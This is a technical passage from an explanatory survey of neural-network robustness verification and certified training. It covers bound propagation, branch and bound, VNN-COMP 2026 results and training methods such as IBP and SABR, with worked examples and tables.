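The left side minus the right side is a convex function of the pixels, so it is largest at a corner of the box. At all four corners the two sides are equal, and both are 2 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = −1. The inequality therefore holds for every image in the box, and since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 2.

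Finding such constraints takes a lot of computation, because a group of k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of zero and positive outputs and the tightest joint constraints have to cover all of them. Practical tools therefore work with small groups and must choose which units to group. Even the best joint constraints on each whole layer leave some networks with arbitrarily loose bounds, by the theorem of Mao, Zhang and Vechev in the previous section.

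### Results from 2018 and 2019

The first linear-bound methods gave up some precision for a large gain in speed. One of them, Fast-Lin, gives both lines of a ReLU the slope λ. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), on small networks for handwritten digits, Fast-Lin proved a radius within a factor of two or three of the smallest harmful change, which the exact solver Reluplex had found. Fast-Lin was over 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. CROWN, which chooses the lower line more freely, proved radii 19% to 20% larger than Fast-Lin's in less than twice the time.

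In 2019, Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ. For each network, they used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 test images. The table shows the share of these images that each method proved robust. Brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Radius ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 fully connected hidden layers | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| Digits, tanh activations | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
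| Digits, 6 hidden layers, convolutional | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| Digits, same convolutional network | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 hidden layers, convolutional | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly gained most on the tanh network, while DeepZ was slightly ahead in one row of the table. DeepPoly was also up to seven times faster on fully connected networks. It was slower on the convolutional networks in the table, averaging 331 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, compared with 46 for DeepZ. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many zero coefficients in convolutional layers, which DeepZ's implementation exploited better.

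The convolutional networks in the table and the largest network in the comparison, a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units, had special training that makes proofs easier. On the digit classifier, DeepZ and DeepPoly both proved 97% of images robust at a radius of 0.1, with DeepZ taking 133 seconds per image and DeepPoly 400. On ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with fully connected layers, DeepPoly proved between 53% and 84% of images robust at a radius of 0.001, which is only a quarter of a grey level.

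### Networks with millions of units

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which generates fast programs for analyses such as DeepPoly. On a digit classifier with the same design as the 88,500-unit one, Scepter's DeepPoly takes 0.04 seconds per image at a radius of 0.14, about 10,000 times faster than in 2019. Much of that gain comes from using a modern graphics processor instead of an ordinary processor.

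Scepter separates structural decisions from arithmetic, which earlier programs mix. The structural decisions determine which coefficients can be nonzero, which ones are equal, and which blocks of numbers to multiply. For a given type of analysis, they depend on the layout of the network, not on its weights or the input box. Earlier programs make these decisions on the main processor during the analysis, so the graphics processor often waits, and they repeat them for every image. Scepter makes them once, in advance, and then generates a program that contains almost only arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, its bounds equal those of the original analysis.

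This allowed DeepPoly to run on two image networks, ResNet50 with 2.94 million units and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. None of the four other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison finished on either. The largest network any of them completed was ResNet34, with about 968,000 units. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. The table gives Scepter's times per image, in seconds.

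| Network | Units | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 3,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00007 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,080 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 21 | 8 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 2.94 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | not completed | 190 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13.6 million | 2.4 | 2.4 | not completed | 909 |

DeepPoly takes 15 times as long as IBP on the small network and about 1,500 times as long on ResNet50. CROWN-IBP takes about as long as IBP because it back-substitutes only from the outputs, so almost all of DeepPoly's extra time goes into bounding the hidden units.

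An analysis counts as complete if the program returns bounds within the 1,000-second limit, but those bounds may still be too loose to prove anything. The times above would be about the same whether the margin was positive or negative.

The boxes in these runs were also tiny, with a radius of 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16, or about 0.01 and 0.02 grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A box of that size around an ordinary picture with whole-number channel values contains no other such picture. Even a successful proof would therefore not cover visible changes, and wider boxes make more ReLUs unstable and loosen the bounds.

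Faster bounds lead to more proofs when a verifier can split the input box and analyse the parts separately. One test used 80 stability properties of a drone controller, which is a far smaller network. Scepter's DeepPoly settled all 80 within 25 seconds each, while the same procedure with auto_LiRPA, a widely used bounding library, settled 12.

### Attention layers

Vision transformers need linear bounds for products of two varying values. If x lies in [l, u] and y in [l′, u′], then (x − l)(y − l′) and (x − l)(u′ − y) are never negative. Multiplying out gives one lower and one upper bound:

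l′x + ly − ll′ ≤ xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′

Abstract domains that use linear bounds keep the connection between x and y when both depend on the same pixel. Suppose x is a pixel in [0.4, 0.6] and y is 1 − x. The product xy lies between 0.24 and 0.25, but the interval rule gives [0.16, 0.36]. The linear lower bound is 0.4x + 0.4(1 − x) − 0.16, which equals 0.24 because the x terms cancel. The linear upper bound is 0.2x + 0.16, which is at most 0.28.

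An attention layer contains many such products. It compares every patch of the picture with itself and every other patch, passes the results through a softmax, and multiplies them by values that also depend on the picture. With 64 patches, there are 4,096 comparisons, each a sum of products, and the errors in their bounds carry over into the softmax and the final multiplication.

Not all tools fully support these layers yet. Luna has rules for convolutions, ReLU and sigmoid but none for softmax or for products of two varying values. The 44 networks in the Scepter tests include no transformers. Alpha-beta-CROWN can handle transformers, and it proved more than half of the vision-transformer cases described earlier.

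## How does splitting turn bounds into a definite answer?

When a bound is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can split the set of images and bound the output on each part. Smaller sets usually have tighter bounds, and a margin that is positive on every part is positive on the whole set. This is called branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, trace it to optimisation research from 1960 and show that several earlier network verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases.

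The verifier keeps a list of open parts, which at first contains only the whole box. It takes a part from the list and calculates a lower bound on the margin there. If the bound is positive, that part is finished. Otherwise, the verifier runs the network on some images in the part. If one of them has a negative margin, it is a counterexample and the search ends. If none does, the verifier splits the part and adds the pieces to the list. When the list is empty, the property holds. If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound among all the parts is still a sound bound for the whole box.

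### Splitting the pixels

The simplest way to split a box is to cut the pixel intervals. For the two-pixel network, IBP gave the margin a₁ − 3a₂ − 0.3 a lower bound of −0.1, which doesn't settle whether the margin is always positive. Cutting both pixel intervals in half divides the box into four smaller boxes.

| x₁ | x₂ | Lowest a₁ | Highest a₂ | Lower bound of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
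| [0.4, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.6] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.6] | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| [0.4, 0.5] | [0.4, 0.5] | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.5] | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Three quarters are finished, but the remaining one has a lower bound of 0.0, which does not rule out a tie. Cutting it into four gives lower bounds of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. All the parts now have positive lower bounds, so the network chooses class A for every image in the box. The proof took nine interval calculations: one for the box, four for the quarters and four for the smaller pieces.

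The lowest bound always belongs to the piece that contains the corner (0.6, 0.4), where the true minimum of 0.1 occurs. As the width of this piece falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, its bound rises from −0.1 to 0.0 to 0.05. The error equals the width of the piece, so it halves with every round.

Splitting also helps find counterexamples. If the constant in logit B is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the network classifies that corner as B, so splitting can never make the bound there positive. But a verifier that tests the centre of every piece finds a counterexample in the fourth round, at (0.59375, 0.40625), where the margin is −0.0125.

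The procedure can run forever if the true minimum is exactly zero. With a constant of 0.4, the two classes tie at the corner and A never scores below B. The interval bound for the corner piece is then always the negative of that piece's width, so it gets closer to zero as the piece shrinks but never reaches it.

### Splitting the ReLUs

A verifier can also split an unstable ReLU with input z into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

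The only unstable ReLU in the two-pixel network has the input x₁ − x₂. The earlier calculation of the exact margin showed that the margin is at least 0.5 when this input is at most 0, and at least 0.1 when the input is at least 0. Every image falls into at least one of these cases, so A always wins.

This proof replaces a₂ with 0 in the first case and with x₁ − x₂ in the second, then writes the result in terms of the pixels, as the linear-bound method does. With plain intervals, splitting doesn't improve the bound of −0.1 in the second case, because a₁ still ranges over [0.8, 1.2] and a₂ over [0, 0.2].

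A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations of cases (*Learning to Split*, 2025). Within each combination the network is one affine function, and a linear program can find its exact minimum. ReLU splitting is therefore complete if the verifier handles the final cases exactly. Most proofs need far fewer than 2ᴺ cases, because stable ReLUs need no split and a positive lower bound can prove the property for a part before all its ReLUs are split.

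According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), this completeness extends to other activation functions made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, but not to sigmoid or tanh. Splitting a sigmoid's input interval gives two shorter curves, which straight lines fit more closely but never exactly. Splitting the network's input works with any of these functions.

### Why image verifiers split ReLUs

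Bunel and colleagues list some advantages of input splitting. It is simple, it tightens the bounds in every layer, and it never creates a part that contains no inputs. An earlier version of their work, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), proposed a method that splits only the inputs.

Splitting input intervals is difficult for images because they have so many channels. Suppose a unit takes in all 3,072 channels of a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of equal size. Halving one channel's interval narrows the unit's interval by 1 part in 6,144, or 0.016%. Halving every channel's interval would divide the input box into 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Splitting a ReLU, by contrast, removes all of that unit's relaxation error, even though the unit may depend on many pixels. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls ReLU splitting "far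 more efficient" for such inputs.

In the 2026 competition, Agate, which combines input splitting with plain intervals, proved a smaller share of the true properties on networks with more inputs. It proved 85 of 139 for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and 162 of at least 418 for sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. On MetaRoom, whose images have 5,376 channel values, it proved none, while other tools proved 93. The MetaRoom networks are also larger, so the number of inputs may not be the only reason. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

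### Why the exact problem is NP-hard

ReLU splitting can take exponential time, and probably every complete method does in the worst case, because a small ReLU network can encode a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause has three parts, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

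ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit per clause, the sum of their outputs counts the false clauses, so the formula is satisfied when the sum is 0.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 0.5 would make all these units output 0. A second output therefore adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

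over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the property forbids both outputs from being 0 at once, a counterexample is exactly a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for checking every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Most researchers believe that this is impossible.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances can still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were satisfiable, and four tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, settled all 100 instances.

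### Putting the splits into the bounds

Each ReLU case comes with a constraint on the images, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Ignoring it can make the bounds useless. The quantity |x₁ − x₂|, which the network with a residual connection computed as 2a₂ − x₁ + x₂, has a minimum of 0. In the case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, it equals x₁ − x₂. The lowest value of this formula over the whole box is −0.2, at the image (0.4, 0.6), which violates the constraint. The other case also gives −0.2. There are no more ReLUs to split, so a verifier that ignores the constraints cannot prove a lower bound above −0.2.

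A linear program can include the constraints, but solving one for every part is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put them into back-substitution instead. For images with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from the output cannot raise it, as long as β is not negative. So the output is at least

(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂)

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −0.2 × |1 − β|. It is −0.2 for β = 0 (the bound without the constraint), −0.1 for β = 0.5, and 0 for β = 1. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the program can improve β by gradient steps and stop at any time, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. In a deeper network, each split ReLU has its own β. Back-substitution adds the β term when it reaches that ReLU's layer, then carries it back to the pixels with the other coefficients.

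The same terms reveal combinations of cases that contain no images. Suppose another ReLU has the input x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. It cannot be positive when x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, but a verifier may still create this combination by splitting both ReLUs. With the same β for both constraints, the lower bound gains

β(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) = 0.1β

This grows without limit as β rises, so the bound becomes positive and the part is finished. Wang and colleagues prove that beta-CROWN with ReLU splitting is complete. With the best slopes and multipliers, and with fixed bounds on the hidden units, it gives the same result as the linear program.

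### Many quick bounds or a few slow ones

Wang and colleagues compared methods on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per property. The linear-programming results come from earlier work. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while FSB calculates the bounds for the most promising candidates before choosing.

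| Bounding method | Choice of ReLU | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Beta-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Beta-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, the linear programs took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while beta-CROWN took less than half a millisecond. Much of this speedup comes from graphics processors, which can bound many branches at once. The better splitting rule cut the number of branches by more than half.

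Splitting can greatly increase the number of images proved robust, even if the verifier stops early. On a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, DeepPoly proved 1% of 200 images robust at a radius of 0.3, taking a tenth of a second per image. Beta-CROWN with splitting proved 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. PGD attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be proved robust by any method.

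In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save time by not bounding every part. The bound usually rises with each split, so their program makes several splits at once and then searches back for the point where the bound first became positive. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on five networks for digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. The bound does not always rise, because the gradient steps may find worse slopes after a split. In four of the networks, the bound never fell along at least 97% of the paths from the original problem to a final part, but in the fifth this was true of only 72%.

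### Mixed-integer programs and cutting planes

A mixed-integer program leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. It is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that gives each unstable ReLU, with input range [l, u], a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These inequalities force a = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0, and a = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same triangle that ImageStars use. Splitting on δ = 0 and δ = 1 is the same as splitting the ReLU. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses such programs for smaller networks.

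Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that remove impossible points from a relaxation without removing any real ones. For example, the joint constraint on ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in the previous section lowered the upper bound on their sum from 3 to 2 without any splitting. A verifier can also derive cutting planes from branches it has finished. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be binary variables that equal 1 when their ReLUs are positive. If the verifier has proved that no counterexample makes both ReLUs positive at once, it can add δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 while it searches the other branches. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses both general and branch-derived cutting planes.

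### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, compares complete tools with simpler ones. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, with settings each tool's developers had chosen. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and many of them did not involve images.

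A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it, and the others score proportionally. Without this scaling, one benchmark of sentence classifiers would account for almost a third of the result because it has 1,080 instances.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
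|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN had or tied for the top score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, produced more proofs than PyRAT but ranked lower because of penalties. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, came ninth.

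Vibecheck was new in 2026. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, adjustable ReLU slopes and mixed-integer programs, with a fast branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". It received no penalties and came within 3% of the score of alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018.

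### What the image results measure

The leading tools left some instances unsettled in several image benchmarks, including the three in the table below. The first four numeric columns give alpha-beta-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 178 |
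| Certifiably trained networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN thus settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, or 80%, with 127 proofs of robustness and 33 proven failures. The share of proofs, 63.5%, is not a robustness rate for test images in general, because the benchmark's designers, who also develop alpha-beta-CROWN, removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. A random sample would have contained more easy proofs. The designers also kept some images with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report proofs.

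The designer of the third benchmark selected even more strongly for difficulty. It uses six networks trained to make proofs easier. Alpha-beta-CROWN first checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The designer then sorted the images by how long the check took and drew ten for each network:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
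- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

So the verifier had already failed once on 18 of the 60 instances, or 30%. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 in the competition, where the time limit averaged 360 seconds. It still scored 100 on the benchmark because no other tool settled more.

Competition results on large networks also depend on the input boxes. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but some of the boxes let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 channel values vary.

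The 60,000 checks behind the third benchmark are a better measure of how often verification fails on such networks, because they cover every test image. Of these checks, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Each ran for 1,000 seconds, so the verifier spent almost 35 days of computing time on checks that gave no answer.

The timeouts were unevenly distributed across the networks and make them hard to compare. Two of the six networks classify CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 2/255. The narrower one has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timeouts on 6.58% of the images, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28% and timeouts on 14.33%, so its range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust.

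## Can a network be trained so that interval bounds are tight?

For any given classifier, the existence theorem guarantees a network that approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds, but no efficient method for building such a network works in general. In practice, researchers use certified training, which means training a network from the start to have useful bounds. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are based on IBP.

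### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. For a classifier, the usual loss on one picture is the cross-entropy

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where mᵢ is the margin of the correct class over the incorrect class i, and the sum runs over all incorrect classes. Large positive margins bring the loss close to 0.

Gowal and colleagues calculate the loss a second time from worst-case logits, which combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all other classes. A lower margin always means a higher loss, so this second loss is at least as high as the loss for any image in the box. If it is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every margin has a positive lower bound, which proves the network robust throughout the box.

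In the two-pixel network, with A as the correct class, the loss is 0.40 at the centre of the box and reaches 0.64 at the corner (0.6, 0.4). The worst-case logits, 1.4 for A and 1.9 for B, give a loss of 0.97. Merging the subtraction into the last layer raises the lower bound on the margin to −0.1, which reduces the worst-case loss to 0.74. Gowal and colleagues use this merged version in training.

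The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

Every step of IBP is an addition, a multiplication or an activation function, so ordinary training software can calculate how each weight affects the bounds. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target, which may be larger than the radius used in testing.

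Gowal and colleagues found it necessary to increase ε gradually. Standard starting weights make the intervals extremely wide after a few layers. If training began with the full box, it could easily lower the loss by shrinking the weights until every picture had nearly the same logits. The original method increased ε over hundreds of passes through the training pictures. Shi and colleagues later shortened this process by using smaller starting weights and batch normalisation.

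On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with PGD attacks. An earlier certified method based on linear relaxations took two minutes.

IBP training also gave better guarantees than earlier methods on most of the problems tested. It raised certified accuracy from 80.68% to 91.95% for digits with ε = 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These figures come from an exact solver, but IBP alone certified nearly as many images. On the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it certified 31.56% of the test images, compared with the solver's 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

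### What happens to the weights

The two-pixel network shows how training can tighten a bound while making the network less robust. Pixel x₁ raises the margin through a₁ and lowers it three times as strongly through a₂. The two effects partly cancel in the true range, but IBP adds their sizes. Suppose a training step replaces x₁ in the first unit with a bias of 0.5, so that a₁ = x₂ + 0.5.

| Quantity | Original network | Changed network |
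|---|---|---|
| Margin at the centre | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True lowest margin | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| IBP lower bound | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Worst-case loss from IBP | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The IBP loss falls, so IBP training favours the change. But the true lowest margin also falls, and the two classes now tie at one corner of the box.

The bound is exact in the changed network because all paths from a given pixel to the margin now have the same sign, which is the condition for exact bounds described earlier. Mao and colleagues prove that, for chains of affine layers and under some technical assumptions, a small training step to reduce the extra loss caused by the box never lowers the tightness. This fits the large rise in tightness they measured after IBP training.

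Training a network to satisfy the sign condition lowers its ordinary accuracy, because many useful combinations of weights violate it. For example, an edge detector subtracts one pixel from another, and later layers often combine overlapping edges with different signs.

Compressing the image also widens the intervals. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have channels, so a network could in principle reduce an image to k numbers and still recover it. Mao and colleagues analyse a linear version of this, with randomly oriented features and a very large number of channels. IBP then multiplies the radius of a box by about 2k/π on average, which is about 64 for k = 100. Even the tightest box around the recovered images is about 8 times as wide as the original box for the same k. IBP training therefore discourages compression, and wide layers help because they need less of it.

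In experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks trained using interval bound propagation (IBP), doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at a perturbation radius of 2/255. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers trained at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers.

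Gowal and colleagues also trained a 1,000-class classifier on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Ordinary training gave 51.16% accuracy. IBP training at a radius of 1/255 gave 15.96% accuracy and 6.13% certified accuracy.

### Looser bounds that train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with tighter bounds usually works worse, even though tighter bounds would seem to need less distortion of the weights. They trained the same networks with five bounding methods and certified each network with the method used to train it. The tightness score in the table measures how much each method can prove about one ordinarily trained digit classifier over a range of radii. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training, at a radius of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

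| Bounding method | Tightness score | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox method carries exact linear expressions through stable ReLUs and uses plain intervals for unstable ones. Its bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so it can certify every image that IBP certifies on the same network. With perfect training, hBox would therefore do at least as well as IBP, so its lower results mean that training failed to find the best weights.

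Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable bias w between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, and IBP computes it exactly. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0, which also gives 1. When w is positive, it switches to slope 1, and the lower bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0. The gradient is zero just before the jump, so it doesn't reflect the coming drop. The hBox bounds also jump, at points where a ReLU becomes stable.

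Bounds can also depend on the weights in a complicated way, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. If training moves the first layer's weights along a straight line, the IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), so their bounds are ratios of polynomials, and each further layer can raise the degree. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000. Such a loss may have many local minima where training gets stuck. DeepZ is highly sensitive but has no jumps, hBox has jumps but low sensitivity, and CROWN has jumps and high sensitivity.

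Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps in isolation. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount, then compared this smooth version with versions that widened the intervals less but introduced jumps. With a widening of up to 1, the smooth version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0% on digits. A tighter version with few jumps reached 81.8%, while one with very many jumps reached only 57.0%. At a widening of 0.01, all versions were within about one percentage point of each other.

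The harm from jumps can outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, but how much jumps matter depends on the setting. Attempts to repair the tighter methods produced no version that beat IBP. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for instance, made its bounds much looser. But IBP was not best in every test. On clothing pictures with a fully connected network, CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

The CROWN-IBP results above come from training with CROWN-IBP bounds throughout. These bounds are computed by back-substituting only from the outputs. The CROWN-IBP training method instead starts with these bounds and gradually replaces them with plain IBP bounds. It often beats IBP training because it uses the tighter bounds early without depending on them at the end.

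### Mixing attacks with bounds

PGD training uses the loss at the worst image an attack finds, which can be lower than the true worst-case loss. IBP training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss that can be much too high. Newer methods aim for a value between the two.

*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which uses PGD to find an adversarial image and then applies IBP to a small box around it. This box stays inside the original one, and its radius is a fraction τ of ε. The method is the same as PGD training when τ = 0 and full IBP training when τ = 1.

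In the two-pixel network, suppose PGD finds the corner (0.6, 0.4) and τ is 0.4. The small box is then [0.52, 0.6] for x₁ and [0.4, 0.48] for x₂. On this box, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.02 on the margin, so the loss is 0.68, between the true worst-case loss of 0.64 and the full IBP loss of 0.74. But if PGD stops at (0.4, 0.4), as it does from half of all starting points, the SABR loss is only 0.57. This is below the true worst-case loss, so a low SABR loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. After training, a sound verifier still has to check every picture over the whole box.

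MTL-IBP calculates both losses and adds them, as Kaulen and colleagues describe:

L = α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × PGD loss

In the same example, α = 0.1 gives 0.65 if PGD finds the worst corner. A small α lets the network keep weights that give loose IBP bounds, but still discourages the loosest bounds.

Mao and colleagues measured how these choices affect a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. Tightness is again the true output width divided by the IBP width. IBP-R, another mixed method, uses IBP bounds only as a weak penalty. Its accuracy figures come from earlier work.

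| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

The network with the loosest interval bounds has the highest certified accuracy at the smaller radius, because a complete verifier can compensate for the looseness, but networks with tighter bounds do better at the larger radius. Mao and colleagues also found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box used in training (τε for SABR), which explains why small boxes distort the weights less.

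Modern certified training therefore often produces networks about which IBP can prove very little. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports an extreme case for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On a network trained with STAPS, which combines SABR's small boxes with attacks on the later layers, IBP certified only 0.72% of the test images, while a complete verifier certified 64.21%. On an IBP-trained network, IBP certified 54.22% and the complete verifier 55.99%.

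### Certified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues give figures for the six MTL-IBP networks used in the 2026 competition's benchmark of certifiably trained networks. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for each problem. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Problem | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of correct answers proved robust |
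|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 62% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 (wide network) | 41.89% | 28.35% | 68% |

The certified figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of time on some images. Even so, training for certification clearly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90% of test images correctly, while the network trained for changes of 8 grey levels labels fewer than 60% correctly.

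Since 2018, certified accuracy has improved much more at small perturbation radii than at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it has risen by 16 percentage points from the 50.02% that Gowal and colleagues reported. At 8/255, it has risen by only 3.5 points from their 32.04%.

### How to compare training methods

Most papers report one standard accuracy and one certified accuracy for each method. But settings such as κ, τ and α trade one accuracy for the other, so these figures depend partly on which trade-off the researchers chose. Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that no other result beats on one measure while at least matching on the other.

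They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and problem, then checked the most promising networks with alpha-beta-CROWN. The table compares some of their results with those from the papers that introduced or improved each method. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Problem | Method | Earlier result | After systematic tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
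| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
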